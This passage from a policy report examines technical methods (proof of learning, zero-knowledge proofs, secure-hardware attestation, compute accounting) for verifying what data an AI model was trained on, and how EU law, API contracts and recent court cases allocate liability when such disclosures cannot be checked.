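This may be a missed opportunity, since an auditor already inside a company could compare its training summary with its data inventory and storage records for much less than a separate inspection would cost. The recruitment firm could ask for this comparison in its contract, but a small customer has little chance of getting it from a large provider.

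## Whether a developer can prove what it trained on without publishing it

In principle, a developer could prove that its model came from a particular dataset without revealing anything else about the data. Such a proof could satisfy both those who want outsiders to check training disclosures and developers who want to keep their records secret. xAI could hide its legal sources from OpenAI, and the AI Office would not have to take xAI's word for what it trained on. Even the recruitment firm might be able to check the proof. A proof could also stop a developer from giving inspectors a different dataset from the one it used.

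No existing method does all of this for a large model. The methods that need the least computation require the developer to show the data to a verifier, the person or body that checks the proof. Methods that hide the data even from the verifier are still far too slow for a full training run. Secure hardware may be a workable compromise, but the verifier then has to trust the chip maker.

### Proof of learning

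Most of the methods that need less computation build on proof of learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Proof-of-Learning*. It was mainly meant to help developers prove they had trained a model that someone else claimed, but the training records it uses can also support claims about data.

A model learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of documents, calculates how the weights should change to predict those documents better (the gradient), and updates them:

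new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient depends on the batch, so different documents normally lead to different weights. Proof of learning uses this as follows:

1. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps. It also records which documents were in each batch, a hash (or digest) of them, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The verifier picks a segment, which is the stretch of training between two checkpoints, and loads the first checkpoint.
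3. The verifier repeats the *k* steps with the recorded batches and settings, arriving at weights W′.
4. The verifier compares W′ with the developer's second checkpoint, W, and accepts the segment if distance(W′, W) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ is necessary because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips. If δ is too small, honest developers fail the test, and if it is too large, a dishonest one could add other data without being detected.

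The developer can keep the dataset private until someone asks for a check, publishing only the hashes at first and later handing over the documents for the chosen segments. If it used each document once, a verifier who re-runs 1% of the training sees about 1% of the data. Storage is also manageable. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 200 terabytes, plus any other data needed to resume training from each one.

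The verifier also needs to check the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, the verifier can test whether they look random. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Otherwise, a developer could build on someone else's model and document only its own additions.

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would license web data to developers, who would have to use proof of learning to show that they had trained on nothing else. They expected the checks to be expensive and developers to be reluctant to reveal their weights.

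According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later work found that dishonest developers could produce false proofs under the first schemes with little effort. Researchers are still developing the idea. In *OVIG* (2026), a customer who hires a contractor to train a model publishes the dataset and training rules in advance. A committee then re-runs random segments of the training, and the contractor is paid only if they all pass. This could work well for outsourced training on public data, but not for a developer that wants to keep its dataset secret.

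### Proof of training data

Proof of learning is designed to stop people who want to avoid the computation that training requires. A developer hiding a pirated library might instead be willing to use extra computing power to produce a convincing fake. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a harder goal for its protocol, which is to make it infeasible to find a second dataset that would pass as the source of the same weights, even with as much computing power as the developer can realistically use.

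The protocol starts before training. The developer hashes every document *d*, joins the hashes together with a random number *r* of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it processes the documents. Removing one book from the dataset, or changing one letter, changes the seed and the whole order. The developer therefore cannot take the pirated books out afterwards and claim that the remaining data produced the same training run. It also cannot easily craft fake documents that push the weights in a direction it wants, because it does not know what the weights will be when the model reaches each document.

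After training, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which consists of the dataset, code, settings, and checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the seed and rejects the transcript if the starting weights don't match it.

The verifier then runs a memorisation check on every segment. Language models briefly remember the texts they have just trained on better than other texts, and this effect fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it by comparing the model's loss on a document with its average loss on held-out documents that it never trained on:

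memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

Suppose the average held-out loss and the loss on one document from a segment are both 3.05 before the model trains on that segment. Afterwards, the held-out loss is 3.00 and the document's loss is 2.90. Memorisation, the gap between the two, has risen from 0 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on that document in that segment. One document is weak evidence, so the verifier samples about 1% of each segment and counts how many documents show a larger rise than the median for the whole dataset. If the claimed order were false, about half would, and the probability of at least 70 out of 100 doing so would be about one in 25,000.

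The verifier also looks for sudden jumps in the weights or the held-out loss, then re-runs the suspicious segments of training and some random ones. If the weights from a re-run are too far from the developer's checkpoint, the verifier investigates further.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They also tried to cheat:

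- They joined the start of one training run to the end of another, which could hide everything the second run had learned before the join. The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no memory of the data it had supposedly processed earlier.
- They filled such a jump with invented checkpoints. These failed the memorisation check.
- They claimed data that the model had not trained on. The check picked this up even when they had left out only 5% of a segment.
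- They added undeclared data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more from GitHub. The memorisation check missed both, because the verifier cannot test documents it does not know about. But the weights changed unusually much in that segment, and a re-run exposed the difference.

The last result matters most for completeness claims because it shows that a verifier can sometimes detect missing data without knowing what is missing. Neither an API customer nor an inspector searching the developer's dataset can do this.

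The protocol takes little computing power as long as the verifier re-runs little of the training. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, excluding any re-runs, take as little as 1.3% of the computing power used for training. The verifier calculates four losses for every 100 documents in the training run, and each calculation takes about a third as much computing power as training on a document, so the total is 4% × 1/3.

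The protocol also has serious limits, because the verifier sees the data, weights and code, and the developer has to trust it to keep them secret. That may be acceptable if the verifier is the AI Office, which already has confidentiality duties, but a customer could not check the proof. The researchers suggest running the tests on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier would hold only hashes outside the cluster.

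The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning either, because the developer cannot hash in advance data that the model generates during training. Reinforcement learning is a large part of how developers train current models, so the protocol leaves out much of post-training. Choi and colleagues also say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, since a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without the verifier noticing.

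### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 segments and 5% of them are false because they contain undeclared documents. If re-running a false segment always exposes it, the formula for sampling documents also gives the chance that *n* random re-runs catch at least one:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

Re-running 10 segments gives a 40% chance at about 1% of the cost of training. Re-running 60 gives a 95% chance at about 6%. The same effort achieves much less if fewer segments are false:

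| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance with 10 re-runs | Chance with 60 re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 3% | 16% |

The last row is about the size of the pirated collection Books3, which would fill about three segments of a 10-trillion-token run. A verifier might find those segments by looking for unusual changes in the weights, though Choi and colleagues warn that a developer could hide them by secretly using a lower learning rate. The developer could also spread the books over the whole run, so that the reported data for every segment would be wrong by about 0.3%. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5%, so it is unclear whether a difference this small could be distinguished from ordinary hardware noise.

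Re-running 6% of a large training run also takes a lot of computation. For a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, it would take 3.6 × 10²³ operations, more than all of GPT-3's training. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips would need about four days at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice. The verifier could do less of this work itself by having the developer re-run the segment and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then re-run only a small part of the segment.

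### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For training, the developer would first publish commitments to its dataset and its weights. These commitments are short codes that keep both secret but prevent the developer from changing either one later. The developer would then prove that running a stated training algorithm on the committed data produces the committed weights. The verifier would not see any documents or weights or have to repeat any training, so the recruitment firm could check the proof as easily as the AI Office could.

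Making the proof takes a lot of work because the developer has to turn every calculation in every training step into equations that the proof covers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single reply from a model, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and it often involves randomness.

Early systems handled only simple statistical models such as logistic regression. A later one, zkDL, can prove training steps for a neural network with 10 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues used. Two surveys give different speeds for zkDL. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports under a second per step, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds.

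*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. Proving the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 experiment would take Kaizen more than six months, even if each step took no longer than the classifier's.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove, because it can involve far fewer steps and change only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving such steps in 16.8 to 31.2 seconds each, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Anyone could then check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. The proof also ties the training to a list of data sources and licences, and can enforce limits on how much data comes from each source. But it starts from a public model and doesn't cover that model's earlier training. A company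 that fine-tuned an open model on medical records could use the method to show which records it had used, but it would not help OpenAI show what went into pre-training.

The newest result, from Liang and colleagues, proves how well a finished model performs, but not what data it was trained on. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The researchers report proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that their prototype covers. They achieve these times by leaving the training out of the proof.

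This could still help with membership inference. An auditor could choose a single CV and get the model's exact loss on it, which many APIs don't reveal, along with proof that the number came from the committed weights. But the auditor would not know the test's false-positive rate.

Even a complete proof that a model was trained on a committed dataset would be of little use to a novelist unless the developer also proved something about the dataset's contents, for example that no document in it shares a long passage with her book. To prove that, the developer would have to search trillions of tokens inside the proof, and the search could miss a paraphrase, as any ordinary search can.

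### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware is much faster, because the developer trains more or less as usual while the chips record what happens. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, so that even the operator cannot read or alter it. As in attested inference, the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on recent AI chips, the attestation covers the software loaded at launch and the signature traces back to the manufacturer.

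An attestation made at launch does not normally cover the training data, which the program may load later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a design by the company EQTY that does cover it. Keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the initial software and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the data and code that the machine loads for training. An auditor needs detailed logs of the software and data to use these signatures, so the auditor still sees what the developer wants to keep secret.

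Guo and colleagues go further by attesting every step that transforms the data. Each record contains hashes of the input, the code and the output. Each step's output is the next step's input, so the records form a chain from the original data to the finished model. If a developer claims to have removed personal information but skipped the filter, the chain will not contain that step. This makes attestation the most promising method for checking claims about process, although it shows only that the filter ran, not that it worked well.

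Their system slowed training by less than 12%. They built it for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data, so the slowdown could differ for a single developer with tens of thousands of chips. The full design also needs changes to the chip maker's firmware. The researchers tested a slightly less secure version on existing AMD processors.

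Older AI chips do not have these features, and training a large model on a secure ordinary processor is usually too slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests having a secure processor keep the model, send the heavy calculations to an ordinary AI chip, and repeat some of them at random to check the answers, much as a verifier re-runs segments.

Anyone relying on an attestation has to trust the machine's physical security as well as the chip maker's keys and firmware. This is a problem because the developer, who has a reason to cheat, may own the machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that Nvidia did not claim its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are also wary, noting that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features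 of leading companies' chips, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024 alone.

Baker and colleagues had in mind governments that might cheat on a treaty. A company hiding a dataset from the AI Office would probably be less determined. It would need engineers willing to tamper with its own chips, and any of them could report it.

Some proposals rely on signatures without secure hardware. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records of the data, code, settings and timing of a training run, tied to a hash of the finished model. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but a developer can still sign a false record. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a separate platform does the training and signs a list of the files it used. This is better evidence if the developer does not control the platform. So far the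 platform handles only tables and images.

| Method | Who sees the data | What the verifier must trust | Reported scale or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | The verifier | Its own tests and hardware | Models of up to 1 billion parameters; 1.3% of training compute, plus re-runs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Nobody outside the developer | The cryptography | 10 million parameters for zkDL |
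| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Nobody outside the developer | The cryptography | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
| Attestation | An auditor who checks the logs | The chip maker and the machine's physical security | Less than 12% slower in federated learning |

### Compute accounting

All of these methods cover only the training that a developer declares. A developer could train an undeclared model on pirated books and use it to write synthetic data for the declared model. The proof for the declared model would still be valid, but the books would not appear in it.

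Compute accounting tries to rule this out by checking whether the declared work explains everything the developer's chips did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic calculation, which a cloud company could make from its billing and usage records:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days if it runs at 40% of full speed. If the developer's declared work adds up to only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the remaining capacity is enough for another training run nearly three-quarters as large, and the developer should have to explain what else it used the chips for.

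Like a comparison of token totals, compute accounting is much too coarse to find a small dataset. Training a 100-billion-parameter model once on Books3 would take about 1.6 × 10²² operations. If the real utilisation were 41% instead of 40%, the estimated total would be off by about 17 times that amount. Compute accounting can therefore support a claim that there was no other large training run, but not that a list of sources includes every small dataset.

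*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out how inspectors could check a developer's training runs without relying on its records. Each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments and keep a hash of it. The developer would have to produce a training transcript that explains every hash, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret data centre. By accounting for its training runs in this way, the developer would in effect show that it had not carried out a forbidden one.

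The larger the hidden training run, the fewer chips inspectors need to examine to catch it. At a company with 100,000 chips, they would have to examine about 24,300 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run as large as GPT-3's. For a run about 400 times as large, 60 a year would be enough.

Other researchers want to monitor electricity use, because training tends to draw power in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames this as a test of whether a data centre is doing its declared work or has replaced some of it with training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current that individual chips draw. Its monitor learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything different. It flagged all the undisguised training in the development tests, but it could miss hidden training if the examples it learned from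 had included some training. Either method could alert a regulator to a training run that the developer had not mentioned, but neither can identify the data used in it.

More ambitious plans call for new hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The devices could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing power to train, without revealing the details. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that such records could identify the training data by hash. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if the records covered nearly all the work in a data centre, they could support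 limited claims about what did not happen there. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say several technical problems remain.

Cloud records are probably the most realistic starting point for the AI Office. Many developers rent at least some of their chips, and a cloud company's bills are independent evidence of how much computing a developer bought. A developer could split its work between several cloud companies, so the office would need records from all of them.

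### What a proof leaves out

A proof can connect a model to a set of files, but it cannot show how the developer got them. If a developer scans a novel it bought and downloads an identical text from a pirate site, the two files have the same hash and affect the model in the same way. A proof also cannot show that the developer labeled the files honestly. If OpenAI renamed its LibGen folders "Books1" and "Books2", as the authors suing it allege, it could have produced a valid proof that it trained GPT-3 on those two collections without revealing that they came from LibGen.

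The system that Akgül and colleagues describe can also prove that training followed a list of licences, but not that the list is accurate. Someone has to write the list, and an entry marked "licensed" may be false. To check it, an inspector would still need the contract or, for an opt-out, a record of the site's robots.txt file at the time.

Developers could narrow this gap by collecting evidence earlier. A publisher could sign its files when it delivers them under a licence, and the developer could later prove that it used those files. A crawler running on secure hardware could record each page along with the site's robots.txt file at the time. Neither measure would help with the billions of pages developers have already collected.

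The recruitment firm also needs to know that the model it uses is the one in the proof. Chan and colleagues suggest giving a hash of the verified weights to the cloud company that hosts the model, so that the company can refuse to run any others. This does not work if the developer runs the model on its own hardware. The firm would then need attested inference, with the same hash in both the proof and the attestation.

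### What has to happen before training

Most of these schemes cannot be added after training. Under the protocol of Choi and colleagues, the developer must finish preparing the dataset, hash it and derive the seed before the first training step. It can add data later by hashing each new batch and deriving a new seed, provided the batch is large. The developer must also save its checkpoints, keep the exact version of the data it used, and agree with the verifier on a tolerance for re-runs. Attestation requires the secure features to be on from the start, and compute accounting requires records that cover the whole period.

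A full proof is therefore impossible for models already on the market, but a partial one is possible for some. The developers of Pythia had published their checkpoints and the exact order of their data, so Choi and colleagues could run the memorisation check on those models even though they had not been trained with the protocol in mind. A commercial developer that has kept the same records could let the AI Office run the check today. The office could not rule out that the developer had chosen or altered the records afterwards, but a convincing forgery would take considerable effort.

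No frontier developer or regulator appears to have adopted any of these schemes by early December 2026. Guo and colleagues write that developers currently make claims about training without proof, and that people accept these claims because of the developer's reputation. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or tested against determined attackers.

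The AI Office could easily adopt one part of this now by asking providers to deposit a single hash of the prepared dataset before training starts. This would cost little and reveal nothing about the data. If the office inspected the provider two years later, it could check that the dataset it received was the one the provider had committed to, and not a version someone had cleaned up since. With a suitable type of hash, the provider could also reveal one document and show that it belonged to the committed dataset without revealing the rest. A provider could still deposit the hash of a clean dataset and train on another, so the office would have to re-run some segments of training to be sure. But the provider would have to decide to deceive the office before training began and keep its records consistent with that decision from then on.

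## Who bears the consequences when a disclosure cannot be checked

The recruitment firm has to sell its software without proof of what went into its supplier's model. If the supplier's statement about training is false or can never be checked, someone still has to bear the loss, whether that is a fine, a withdrawn product, an injury or an unpaid licence fee. EU law leaves much of that loss with the firm at first. The law will soon give injured people new help with evidence, but authors and publishers mostly still have to prove that a provider used their work.

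### The recruitment firm's duties under the AI Act

The firm has never trained a model, but under the AI Act it is the provider of a high-risk AI system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives almost the same example: a software company that uses a foundation model in a system for screening job applicants. Such a company must manage the system's risks, document how it works, build in human oversight and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Its clients, whom the Act calls deployers, have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and keeping the system's logs for at least six months.

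Article 25 requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply with the Act. But it does not explicitly include training records, and it protects the supplier's trade secrets. The AI Office may recommend template terms for these agreements, but suppliers would not have to use them.

Article 25 also covers a company that takes a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, and gives it a high-risk purpose. That company becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The original provider has to cooperate with it unless the original provider has clearly ruled out such uses, which it can do with one sentence in its terms.

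Article 10 requires a provider to examine where its training data came from and how it was prepared, to check for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to ensure that the data sufficiently represents the people the system will be used on. It is unclear whether these standards cover the pre-training data behind a model that the firm only rents. On a broad reading they do, because the software relies on a trained model. The firm could then comply only by trusting its supplier. On a narrow reading, the firm trains nothing, so it falls under the rule for systems developed without training and must apply the standards only to its test data. The narrow reading is more workable, since no API customer could inspect trillions of tokens, but it would leave nobody responsible for whether the pre-training data suits recruitment.

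The technical documentation has a more obvious gap. Annex IV of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe, where relevant, the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how they obtained and selected it. Annex XII entitles the firm to learn the provenance from its supplier, but not the scope or how the data was selected. The firm would have to negotiate for the rest under Article 25 or state in the documentation that it does not know.

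| Duty | What the firm can do itself | What it needs from the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Test the rankings and monitor them in use | The model's known limitations |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Check its own test data and any data it used for fine-tuning | Origin, selection and bias checks of the training data, on the broad reading |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe its software and how it uses the model | Training methods and data |
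| Logging (Article 12) | Record each ranking | The model version that produced it |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the screens on which recruiters review rankings | Very little |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Measure errors on test CVs | Notice when the model changes |

Teichmann notes that this arrangement depends heavily on the quality and completeness of the model provider's documents, and that downstream companies can ask for more where gaps remain. Asking helps when information is missing but much less when it is false, because the same provider answers the follow-up questions.

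These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The supplier's duty under Article 53 to hand over its documents already applies, so the firm can find out now how much those documents leave out.

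### Relying on a supplier's false statement

The Act has no defence for a company that believed its supplier. If the software breaches the high-risk rules, a national authority can fine the firm up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. If the firm answers an authority's request by repeating a false statement from its supplier, it has supplied incorrect information itself and can be fined up to 1% of its turnover, or €20,000.

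Reliance can still reduce the fine, because the authority must consider whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently and how much responsibility it bears. The firm would be in a better position if it had kept the supplier's documents, compared them with the public summary and asked about any discrepancy, and in a worse one if the documents contradicted the summary and nobody at the firm had read both.

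A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, even if the fault lies with a supplier, and this may cost more than a fine. The duty protects job applicants, whom a faulty system can harm even when the provider is honest. However, a false statement about training does not always mean that the system breaks the rules. If the supplier hid a collection of pirated novels, the system's rankings of applicants may be no less fair, but if it hid a large collection of CVs from one industry, the provider would need to test the rankings again.

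Teichmann argues that the law should assign responsibility for each part of a system based partly on who controls it and can foresee what might go wrong with it. By this standard, the supplier should answer for statements about training data, since it chose the data and can look up what it chose. The Act partly reflects this standard, because it lets the AI Office fine the supplier for a misleading document. But the firm would receive none of that money and would have to rely on its contract to recover its own losses.

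### What API contracts promise

The standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud published in 2025 divide the risk in similar ways. Providers revise these terms often. Large customers can negotiate their own, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard version.

All three companies promise an indemnity for certain copyright claims. If a third party sues a paying customer, claiming that the provider's training data infringed intellectual property rights, the provider will defend the case and pay the damages. This is valuable because it works even when nobody can check the disclosure. The customer only has to show that it has been sued over the training data, not that the provider lied about its sources.

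The exceptions matter to a company that builds its own product, though. OpenAI's terms exclude claims that would not have arisen without the customer's application, and Anthropic's exclude claims that arise from combining its service with other technology. The indemnity would probably cover a publisher's claim about the model itself, but might not cover one about what the recruitment software did with the model's output.

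The indemnities also cover only intellectual property claims. They do not cover the losses a recruitment firm is most likely to suffer, which are a fine under the AI Act, a discrimination claim by a rejected applicant, and the cost of moving to another model.

To recover those losses, the firm would need a warranty, which is a promise that a statement is true. None of the three sets of terms specifically warrants that the provider's training disclosures are accurate. OpenAI promises that its services will materially conform to their documentation, and the firm could argue that this includes the documents required by the AI Act, but the clause reads more like a promise about how the service works. Anthropic offers its services "as is", except where its terms expressly promise otherwise. Even with a warranty, the firm would have to prove that the statement was false, which it cannot do.

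The cap on liability would then limit what the firm could recover. In all three contracts, the cap is roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the firm spends €40,000 a year on the API and loses €600,000 withdrawing its product, it could recover at most about €40,000. European legal systems generally do not let a company limit its liability for its own fraud, so the cap might not apply if the firm could prove that the provider knowingly lied.

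Audit rights do not solve this problem either. The data-processing agreements attached to these contracts allow some checks on personal data that the customer sends to the provider, often by letting the customer read an outside auditor's report, but they give no access to the data that trained the model.

The contracts do bind each provider to one exclusion claim, that it won't train its models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. If a provider breaks that promise, the firm can sue for breach of contract without relying on a public summary. The firm would still need evidence, such as a canary from one of its invented CVs turning up in a later model.

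A better clause would make the provider pay when it fails to produce records, even if no one can show that its statement was false. For example, if an authority asks the firm about the model's training data and the provider does not give the authority adequate records within 30 days, the firm could end the contract and recover the cost of switching. A provider could accept this without showing the firm anything confidential. Large providers have little reason to offer such a clause to small customers, which is an argument for including a similar clause in the AI Office's model terms.

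When clients ask about scraped CVs, the firm can protect itself without the supplier's help by telling them what the supplier has stated and that the firm has not been able to verify this. If the firm promises in its own name that the model was never trained on scraped CVs, it takes on a risk that the supplier has declined to accept.

### Evidence under the Product Liability Directive

Contracts cannot take away the rights of people injured by a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were at fault.

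Suppose a health app built on a hosted language model tells a patient that a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, and her kidneys fail. She suspects that the model learned from outdated dosage tables. The directive helps her in three steps:

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
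2. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If she still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, the court must presume a defect, a causal link between the defect and her injury, or both, as long as she shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The second is especially relevant to training records, because a company gains little by refusing to produce them if the court will then presume against it.

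But the app maker does not have the training records, and the order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. To get the records, the patient would also have to sue the model provider. The directive allows this if the model counts as a defective component of the app, and she can then claim the full amount from either company. If the app maker pays, it can try to recover the money from the model provider, but the cap in the API contract may limit how much it gets.

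She may not need the training records anyway. The legal test is whether the app was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and an app that recommends a dangerous dose fails that test regardless of what the model was trained on. A false disclosure is not itself a defect. The records would matter more if the app's answer had been ambiguous, or if the two companies disagreed over whether the model or the app had caused the error.

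The directive does not help someone who loses a job opportunity. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. An applicant whom the recruitment software wrongly ranks last would normally suffer none of these harms. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some over discrimination, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

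EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a court could count the employer's refusal to give any information as one of those facts. A court might draw a similar inference if an employer could not explain how its software ranked people. The employer would probably turn to the recruitment firm, which might have little to offer except its own tests.

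### No evidence of training in Like Company v. Google

Authors and publishers have less help of this kind. The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice is an example. The publisher Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including a Lake Balaton news site. It sued Google in Budapest, claiming that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the claim relies on a special EU right for press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

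Like Company's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. A user named the website and the subject and asked the chatbot to summarise the article. The chatbot described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. Rijo reports that the article mentioned no pool. The figures are also inconsistent, because a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. The answer is very poor evidence that Google had trained the model on the article, because the user supplied the subject and the chatbot appears to have invented much of the rest.

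At the hearing, Google's lawyer accepted that a language model might memorise text but said there was no evidence that this one had reproduced specific articles, as Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* had already called the case "factually murky" and urged the court to be cautious. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had also called the link between the facts and the question about training "spurious at best".

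Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, agreed on 3 November 2026. In the table of contents of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he writes that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. He recommends that the court refuse to answer the two questions about training because they are hypothetical. But he accepts that the chatbot has presumably used the articles to answer users. This use is easier to infer because Gemini can retrieve web pages while it writes a reply.

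Like Company's claim about training faced a legal obstacle as well as a lack of evidence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, Szpunar thinks that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The claim could therefore fail even if Google published a list of every article it had used. Szpunar adds that EU law generally permits training on protected works under the exception for text and data mining, but he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

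The opinion does not bind the judges. According to AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026), the court is expected to rule within about six months and usually follows such opinions. If it follows this one, an important question in European AI law will stay open longer, partly because a small publisher could not show what was in Google's training data.

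The public summary might not have helped Like Company much. The period covered by its claim ended more than a year before the duty to publish summaries began, and even now a local news site could easily fall below the cutoff for the domain list.

### Reproduced lyrics in GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had much better evidence when it sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Users could get ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics with simple prompts, such as asking for the words of a named song.

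The Munich regional court ruled largely in GEMA's favour in November 2025. It compared the lyrics with the chatbot's replies and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that a memorised text inside a model is legally a copy, and that the exception for text and data mining does not cover such copies. It also held OpenAI, not the users who had typed the prompts, responsible for the replies.

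Extraction therefore gave GEMA the evidence of copying that no disclosure had given Like Company. But it works better on widely copied texts, such as the words of a hit song, than on an article from one local news site. If courts accept only this kind of evidence, the owners of popular works will be able to enforce their rights and most other owners will not, even if a provider copied their works in the same way.

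### Proposals to presume use

The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, of 10 March 2026, asks the Commission to propose a different rule, a rebuttable presumption of use. The resolution does not bind the Commission. Under the proposed rule, if a provider had not fully met its transparency duties, a court would assume it had used a protected work unless it proved otherwise. The presumption would cover both training and retrieving pages to answer users' questions. A provider that lost would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs.

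The trigger is much broader than it first appears, because the presumption would depend on the duties set out in the resolution, not those in the AI Act. Under one passage, providers should publish an itemised list of every copyrighted work they used. Developers that train on the open web could not compile such a list, for the reason the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave against California's AB 412. If the Commission copied this passage into law, almost every provider would break the duty and the presumption would apply to almost every work.

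The same trigger could miss a developer that deliberately left its pirated books off a long, plausible list, because the developer would seem to have complied. To invoke the presumption, a novelist would first have to show that the list was incomplete, which is the same problem of proof she had before.

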